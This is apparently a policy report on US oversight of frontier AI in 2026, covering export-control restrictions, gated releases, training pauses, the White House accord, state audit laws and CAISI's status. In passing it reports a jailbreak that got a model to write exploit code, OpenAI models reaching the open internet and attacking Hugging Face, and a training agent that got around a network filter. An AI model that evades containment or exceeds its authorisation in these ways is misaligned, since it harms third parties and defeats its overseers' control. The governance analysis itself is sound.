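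None of these promises includes a number or a deadline. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to detect misuse. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that Fable performed worse after its return.

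### What the tests showed

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. The important question was whether the jailbreak gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, so Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. At least eight models could write the same attack code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

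If those results are right, taking Fable offline kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but another laboratory could check it by running the same prompts. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked ordinary defensive questions and that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

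The officials' worry was still reasonable. Mythos is unusually good at hacking, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using this ability. If researchers could get past them within two days of release, someone else might soon find a more serious jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that other models did not match Mythos. But that comparison is about Mythos's full ability, and Amazon's jailbreak seems to have exposed only a small part of it.

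It is unclear how much CAISI contributed to the decision. Transformer reports that the centre was "only peripherally involved", although it seems to have tested the model days earlier and someone had reportedly briefed Fall on the model's abilities. Kessler suggested a larger role. When a lawmaker asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of Commerce handled assessment and named CAISI. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. Both accounts could be true if CAISI's earlier tests had convinced officials that Mythos was powerful and Jassy's call then persuaded them to act.

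Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and repaired versions of Fable's safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published this judgement, so the wording is Anthropic's. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought the original safeguards were strong, although their supposed weakness was the reason for the restriction. Anthropic doesn't say when the tests took place, so officials acting on 12 June either set aside CAISI's opinion of the original safeguards or didn't wait for it. CAISI was probably more useful in the following weeks, when its tests of the repaired version gave officials a technical reason to back down.

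### Last resort or arbitrary order

In its defence, the administration says it tried persuasion first. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a way to make a cyber weapon work, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He thinks it put its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by pausing access. An official who believes that a dangerous tool is already in public hands can't wait months for a rule. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration also had several concerns at once, including possible Chinese access to the model.

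Critics object mainly to how officials made the decision. The Cato Institute (2026) holds that rules should be public, known in advance and grounded in law, and argues that the order failed to respect the rule of law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Representative Gregory Meeks complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Some critics suspected revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, and Defence Secretary Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, to restrict its new model. Hostility to Anthropic may have made officials act faster and more harshly against it, but it doesn't explain their request to OpenAI.

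In June the government had some technical evidence from Amazon's report and probably from CAISI's earlier results, and Kessler said that the government had evaluated the risk. But according to Anthropic, the government gave it only a verbal account of the jailbreak. The reasons in the letter also did not match the ones officials gave reporters. Without an exact description of the flaw, a developer can't fix it efficiently or show that officials have made a mistake.

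Officials didn't follow a procedure that another company could have prepared for. The Treasury secretary learned of the problem from a chance remark on a call about another subject, and the commerce secretary acted the next day. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the episode highlighted the lack of a consistent framework. A fast decision can still follow a known procedure. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft within a day, and airlines already know which agency will decide, what sort of defect justifies grounding and how a repaired aircraft returns to service.

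The clearest failing was the lack of a standard for ending the restriction. Just Security had asked Commerce in June to state publicly what the threat was and what would remove it. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, but he did not say what result the model had to achieve. The new classifier's 99 percent figure refers to one technique, and nobody has said what percentage was required.

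Anthropic has proposed part of a standard, a method for scoring jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The method scores four things: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, since Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Two officials could therefore use the same four scores and still disagree about whether to stop the model, unless the standard also set how much each score counts and what total is too high.

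Commerce could make its process more predictable without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests it use an existing category for newly controlled technologies to publish the technical features that worry it, so every developer can see where the limit is. This wouldn't settle whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to create a proper framework if the government wants to switch models on and off. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

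### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government also intervened in the release of OpenAI's next model, but without an export-control letter. *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 25 June that OpenAI would limit the first release, and the company confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, and they had asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government.

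CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer questions on the spot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On 7 July, Axios reported that the Commerce Department had approved a wide release, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process.

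This went better than the Fable case. Officials raised their concerns before the public had the model, so nobody lost a service they were using. Government testers also examined the model before the decision to widen access. But Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral again, so other officials probably made the decision. Officials did not publish the test results or say what would have led them to hold the model back. Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod* describes release decisions at the time as case by case.

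The talk of approval is also awkward because Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just watched Anthropic lose its best models overnight. Kessler later told Congress that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary route. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

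### When companies stopped themselves

The government had restricted finished models. Later in 2026, the companies halted some of their own training. None of the five laws clearly allows an official to halt a company's training.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and an automatic score rewards success. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

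On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

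Commerce could probably have blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra with another letter, at least until a court intervened. The legal argument would have been even weaker than in June, since a model that exceeds its instructions has little to do with foreign military intelligence. To impose the training pauses, officials would have had to rely on an untested reading of the Defense Production Act, or bar the foreign staff and hope that the work stopped. They could also have asked for a pause, which a company might have found hard to refuse after June, but it would have had no legal duty to comply.

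Checking the pauses would have been difficult too. An inspector would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, and no federal office has a standing right to see them. Electricity use would not show whether training had stopped, because a data centre can use the same chips to serve customers. The inspector would also need to know what the companies meant by "most capable models" or a "higher-risk" training environment, which are the companies' own terms. The FTC could demand documents that might show a company had misled people about a pause, but only after the pause was over.

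No office clearly had the power to make the pauses last longer, either. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to judge whether they were good enough. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to wait until Lutnick was satisfied. An official who thought OpenAI was restarting too soon could have threatened to restrict its next release. That might have worked for a model meant for sale, but it would have been a weak threat against a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, like the one that helped break into Hugging Face.

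## Relying on outside auditors

When OpenAI paused its training in September 2026, OpenAI itself decided which safeguards would be good enough to restart. An outside auditor could have made that judgement. Under this approach, developers hire auditors and officials check that the auditors are competent and honest, so the government doesn't need enough experts to examine every model. That would suit an office like CAISI, which has about 30 staff, because auditing firms can pay industry salaries and pass the costs on to developers.

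An audit changes what a developer does only if several steps follow one another:

1. Somebody writes a standard for the developer's conduct or its models.
2. A public body accredits auditors and can remove bad ones.
3. The developer gives the auditor access to its models, records and staff.
4. The auditor writes a report that somebody outside the company reads.
5. The developer fixes the problems, or an official orders it to.
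6. A developer that refuses, or an auditor that signs a false report, pays a penalty.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign it.

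The companies promised four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then independently check the same thing. A committee of independent board members will receive both their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

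The first layer covers training, which the government's early-access scheme mostly misses. But the accord is a page of promises. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and creates no certification process. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

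CNA (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies added on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee.

The deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for deciding what they should check. An auditor could spend that month helping to write the standards, but it would then be judging its own advice.

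Three larger questions were still open in early December. The first is who sets the standard. It may be the companies themselves, since they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The second is who will see the audit reports. The accord sends them to the board committee and doesn't mention the government or the public. The third is what happens to a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case against a company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit, but a company could avoid that by saying nothing about the audit.

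Stan reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. The group could settle these questions. The accord also leaves room for a law. According to its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

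### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), it is the first American law to require annual outside audits of frontier developers, while New York's law requires one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to be covered. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

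Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it has complied. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. Meta's stake in Scale AI, for example, would probably bar Scale AI from auditing Meta.

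The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. In its report, the auditor must describe any serious departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

The main weakness is that each developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards it is audited against. The law only lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including theft of model parameters and risks from internal use. A company with a cautious framework could therefore fail its audit while a company with a lax one passed. A developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less.

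State officials may also struggle to check the auditors. A developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying or keeping documents. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they might leave no working papers for an inspector who later doubts the audit. Officials can also demand only redacted copies of the reports, although another clause of the act seems to provide for them to receive some unredacted ones.

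If the auditor finds a violation, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The act gives nobody the power to halt training or delay a release because of a bad audit.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. His reply does not address what auditors should measure.

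### California registers the auditors

California began by regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of AI systems' compliance with state law must be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so the state could check them in a way that Illinois may not be able to. The public can report an auditor's misconduct through the registry, according to the bill's summary on CalMatters.

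SB 813 adds a second tier, in which the state approves "independent verification organisations" that meet higher requirements. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes this framework as voluntary.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, though an audit may help a company defend itself if someone sues over harm from its AI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but these laws still let developers rely on their own assessments. BSA, a trade group for software companies, called the scheme premature because California was setting up verifiers before it had any general rule requiring private companies to use them.

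On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to start parts of the scheme about a year early. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies.

### Federal licences and evaluators on site

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would combine parts of the two states' approaches. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and CAISI would license and oversee the organisations that audit models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations, Transformer reports. As of Transformer's 2026 report, the sponsors had not introduced the draft. It had almost no chance of passing in that Congress because of a clause overriding state laws, and the sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

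Some companies have promised closer scrutiny than any of these laws requires. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing this. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment.

An embedded evaluator could notice things that an annual auditor would probably miss. OpenAI's models were reaching the open internet 46 days before they attacked Hugging Face. An auditor visiting on one random day of the year would have had about a one-in-eight chance of arriving during that period. An evaluator who worked there could have read the warnings as they appeared and asked why nobody had acted.

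But the company can withdraw this access whenever it likes. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited the period METR could study. Federal bank examiners also work inside the largest American banks, but they are government employees with a legal right to inspect the banks' records. An AI evaluator who is there only with the company's permission may hesitate to report something that would lead the company to withdraw it.

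| Arrangement | Who pays | Who licenses the auditor | What the auditor examines | Who can compel the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Nobody | Whether internal controls and monitoring work | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Nobody; the law sets qualifications | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | The attorney general can seek fines |
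| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit | State agency | Controls needed to comply with state law | Nobody can require an audit |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Probably the developer | CAISI | Models | Federal law would require an auditor, but not obedience to its advice |
| Embedded evaluators | For each company to arrange | Nobody | Development as it happens | Nobody |

### What happened at Boeing

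The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft is safe to carry passengers, has for decades relied on manufacturers to do much of its checking. It authorises some of their employees to test parts and approve designs on its behalf. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

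About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's authorised unit, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed conditions. In 2016 the company extended it to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

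An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were doing the FAA's work. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that House investigators later published, 39 percent of respondents reported such pressure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, although a jury acquitted the one prosecutors charged.

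The FAA had detailed standards, its own engineers and test pilots, and the power to refuse a certificate, which is much more than any AI overseer has. These were not enough, because the facts about a late design change stayed mostly inside Boeing. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so an auditor's approval could be out of date within weeks unless the developer has to report every important change.

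The comparison applies less to outside auditors than to the internal teams in the White House accord, because the FAA's delegates were on Boeing's payroll. An outside auditor has other clients and doesn't depend on the developer's managers for promotion. But it knows less about the company, and it may still want its contract renewed.

Congress kept the delegation system after the crashes but tightened it. Under a 2020 law, the FAA has to approve each company employee who acts for it, make more of the decisions about new safety-critical features itself, and penalise managers who interfere with those employees.

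### Why audits work better in finance

Supporters of audits can point to finance, where investors rely on them every day. According to a Mondaq article, finance is already familiar with the principle that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. The article also argues that detailed government rules for AI could quickly become obsolete, while an auditor can adapt.

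Financial audits became useful slowly, and mostly after failures. Congress began requiring them for companies that sold shares to the public in the 1930s, when auditing standards were still thin. In 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of assets. Its auditors had accepted the company's inventory records without checking the warehouses. The profession then made inspecting inventory a normal part of an audit. This history is a fair answer to TechNet and BSA, because auditors had to start work before anyone knew which checks mattered. It also suggests that an AI auditor should test the model itself and not only read the developer's account of its own tests.

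The next big reform followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work, so an honest report could have cost the firm both. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditing firms and can fine or bar them. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their conclusions in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors deliberately choose some risky audits, so the figure overstates the usual failure rate, but it is still high for a profession with a century of practice and agreed rules.

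The best evidence about who should choose and pay the auditor comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported that pollution was just under the legal limit when it was above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). For one group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, it also paid them more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

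A government could copy most of this for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the government would assign each of them an auditor from a licensed list. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, so a similar levy could cover audits. The random rechecks would be harder to copy. Two teams that test the same model may get different results, as the differences between CAISI's own reports show, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should roughly agree. Officials need a test that gives consistent results before they can punish an auditor for a wrong one.

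### The experts a government would still need

Checking auditors takes fewer people than doing the audits. Suppose an auditor gets one check in ten wrong, and an inspector repeats n of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.9^n,

which passes 95 percent when n is 29. If each check took two working days, an inspector would need 58 days per audit. For the six companies that signed the accord, that comes to 348 days a year, or about a year and a half of one expert's time.

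Other staff would have to write the standard, examine licence applicants and investigate complaints. An office of CAISI's current size could probably still supervise the auditors of a handful of companies, but it would have less time for its own tests.

The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise an error when they see one, which takes the same skill as auditing. An official who has never drawn out a model's full ability can confirm that an auditor completed every required test, but not that the auditor tried hard enough to find what the model can do. Testing methods also change quickly, so inspectors would have to keep testing new models themselves to stay competent. If the government disbanded its testing teams because auditors had taken over the work, it would lose the people who could supervise those auditors.

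Ordinary auditors can't do some of the work, because few private firms have the nuclear weapons knowledge that the Energy Department used to test Claude, or know which secret hacking methods the NSA is comparing a model with. Federally funded research centres with security clearances could do part of this work, but the agencies would still have to explain the threat to them and judge their answers.

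The supervisor must also be able to act on what it learns. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence, but a developer could ignore a critical report from a good auditor. After a serious finding, somebody would need the power to order a fix or delay a release. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and kept it out of service for 20 months, until FAA engineers and pilots had tested the repair.

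## Political division and changes of government

Oversight of frontier AI depends much more on individuals than aviation oversight does. CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026, and a president could cancel most of the current federal arrangements by signing an order. The FAA's legal powers and safety standards, by contrast, did not depend on who ran the agency. It got a new head five months into the grounding of the 737 MAX, and the aircraft stayed grounded for another 15 months.

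Three disagreements keep these arrangements unsettled. Advisers and departments compete for control inside the administration. The parties in Congress agree on testing AI but not on binding rules. The federal government and the states dispute who may make such rules.

### Rivalry inside the administration

Collin Burns became CAISI's director in April 2026. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman has since been acting head while also running NIST, which leaves him little time to press the centre's findings on cabinet members. ABC News reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

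The White House has meanwhile sought closer oversight of CAISI. According to Reuters, it planned in October to have three senior CAISI officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this, so it is unclear whether anyone has formally changed jobs.

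Critics fear that CAISI will lose its independence. If its tests showed that a model the president had praised was easy to jailbreak, the testers would have to report this to officials whose job includes promoting American AI. Kratsios told a House hearing in January that CAISI should focus on standards because good ones help the technology spread across industries, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. That is a reasonable aim for a science adviser, but it could make an alarming test result unwelcome.

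Others told the Associated Press that the move could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support them, because CAISI seems to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Fable and Mythos even though it belonged to the department that made it. Britain also shows that testers can work near the head of government and still speak publicly. Transformer notes that Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Her institute continues to publish weaknesses it finds in American models.

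Both readings could be right, since CAISI might gain influence and lose independence at the same time. CAISI publishes so little that outsiders can't easily tell which is happening.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which could settle some of these rivalries. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is to coordinate federal AI work and answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from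 outside government.

The White House announced the force without releasing details, but reporters obtained the charter. It gives the force 120 days to report on the risks of AI, including those to cybersecurity and civil liberties, on standards for advanced models, and on the harm that too much regulation could do. The force must also consider whether the law should require developers to report breaches and jailbreaks to the government. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* adds that the force may look at automated alerts. These could help in cases like the July attack, when OpenAI's staff were slow to recognise what their logs contained.

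Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The deadline for the report, counted from that day, is 12 February 2027. The working group on the White House accord and Michael's incident-reporting system are already under way.

None of the four leaders has a background in building or testing AI models. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Kupor came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was an executive at Uber. Their experience is still useful for parts of the job. From 2017 to 2020, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board that inspects auditing firms. He has cited the commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk, but both have large expert staffs and laws that companies must obey.

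The force will have to get its technical advice elsewhere. It has commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel drawn mostly from outside government. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. Such a panel can summarise research, but it doesn't normally test unreleased systems. The force has no publicly known testers of its own, so it will probably rely on CAISI and the NSA for testing.

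Kupor seems to want more than advice. "We’re not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he told CNBC, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and enforce the law.

The force's main strength is its rank, because a body that includes the vice president and the defence secretary can tell two agencies to stop arguing over who tests a model. But that rank comes entirely from the president, and he did not secure Congress's support. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had not known about the plan before the announcement. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy with congressional backing.

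### The bill to put CAISI into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has been trying to give CAISI a basis in law. He argued in January that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency. CAISI kept many of its functions through the change of government in 2025, but only because the new officials chose to. Kratsios also supported writing the centre into law.

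Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that members worked from, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. It would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also let the Commerce Department pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, about $290,000 a year, which is far above the ordinary federal limit.

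Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment to provide $100 million. He said publicly that he withdrew it because CAISI's needs were uncertain, while Transformer's sources cite a House rule that set a funding ceiling for bills, in this case $20 million. Both explanations could be true. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit of 15 experts.

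The bill would have changed surprisingly little about CAISI's troubles in 2026.

| What happened in 2026 | What H.R. 9363 provides |
|---|---|
| The White House removed a director after four days | The commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term |
| The centre went months without a permanent director | The secretary must appoint the first director within three months; later vacancies have no deadline |
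| Officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments | The director "may" publish evaluations but has no duty to |
| CAISI had little say over Fable and Mythos | The director joins any White House process on AI policy and can write directly to the National Security Council |
| Testing depended on companies' consent | Testing agreements stay voluntary, and the centre gets no power to regulate |

The seat in White House discussions is the most useful of these provisions. It would have given Fall the right to attend the June discussions, although the White House could still have ignored Fall's advice.

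One clause could make oversight harder by barring federal, state and local governments from using information a company gives CAISI to regulate the company's related activity. The clause is meant to encourage companies to be frank, much as protections for pilots encourage them to report their own mistakes. But if a developer told CAISI that its model had escaped a test environment, the Commerce Department might be unable to act on it. The clause clearly covers documents a company hands over, but it is less clear whether it covers what CAISI discovers by testing a model the company has lent it. If it does, the bill would write into law the separation between testing and deciding that began in June.

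According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the full House had not voted on the bill by 17 September, and Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

### Where the parties agree

The unanimous vote was typical of that day's session. The House Science Committee sent ten AI bills to the full House, eight of them unanimously and two with one member opposed, for a combined tally of 322 to 2. The bills fund research, education and measurement, or set up voluntary programmes such as a national database of AI flaws, and none of them imposes requirements on frontier developers.

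Members also avoided voting on some disagreements. They withdrew four amendments to the CAISI bill, including one on child safety. Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, said the majority had threatened to drop a data centre bill if she offered an amendment about the centres' effects on nearby communities. The vote totals are good evidence that both parties want the government to study AI, but they only weakly suggest that the parties would agree to constrain it.

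There are signs of agreement on stronger measures. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has proposed making developers liable for harm. A Republican bill with a Democratic co-sponsor would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could find causes and recommend fixes but could not enforce rules or assign liability. It would still fill a gap, since in 2026 the companies mostly investigated themselves.

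Voters seem readier for binding rules than Congress has been. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that 66 percent of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI. An NBC News exit poll found that 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The exit poll is weak evidence of views on frontier models, because voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about rogue agents would give the same answer. It also measured how much voters cared, not which policy they preferred.

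### Washington against the states

The states have passed the only binding safety rules for frontier developers, so a federal law that overrides state rules (preemption) could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the broadest version of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a group of lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

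The draft Great American AI Act was narrower. For three years it would override state laws on how developers build models, but not state rules on how people use them or general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. The FRONTIER Act, which came out of the same draft in July, would replace those laws with federal duties, including incident reports and reviews by outside organisations.

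Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, argues that fifty different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A single national rule would also have other advantages, since state agencies have no access to the NSA's classified tests and it makes little sense for several of them to receive separate reports about the same escaped model. So far, though, only three states have frontier safety laws, and New York and Illinois modelled theirs on California's. A developer could comply with most of them by meeting the shortest deadline and the strictest audit rule.

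Opponents of preemption want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Twenty-six state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September to prohibit preemption and let states enforce the federal rules, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The timing of preemption also matters. If Congress cancelled the state duties immediately and a federal agency then took two years to write its own, developers would have no binding duty to report incidents during those two years. Congress could avoid this gap by preempting the state duties only when the federal ones take effect.

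### What the November elections changed

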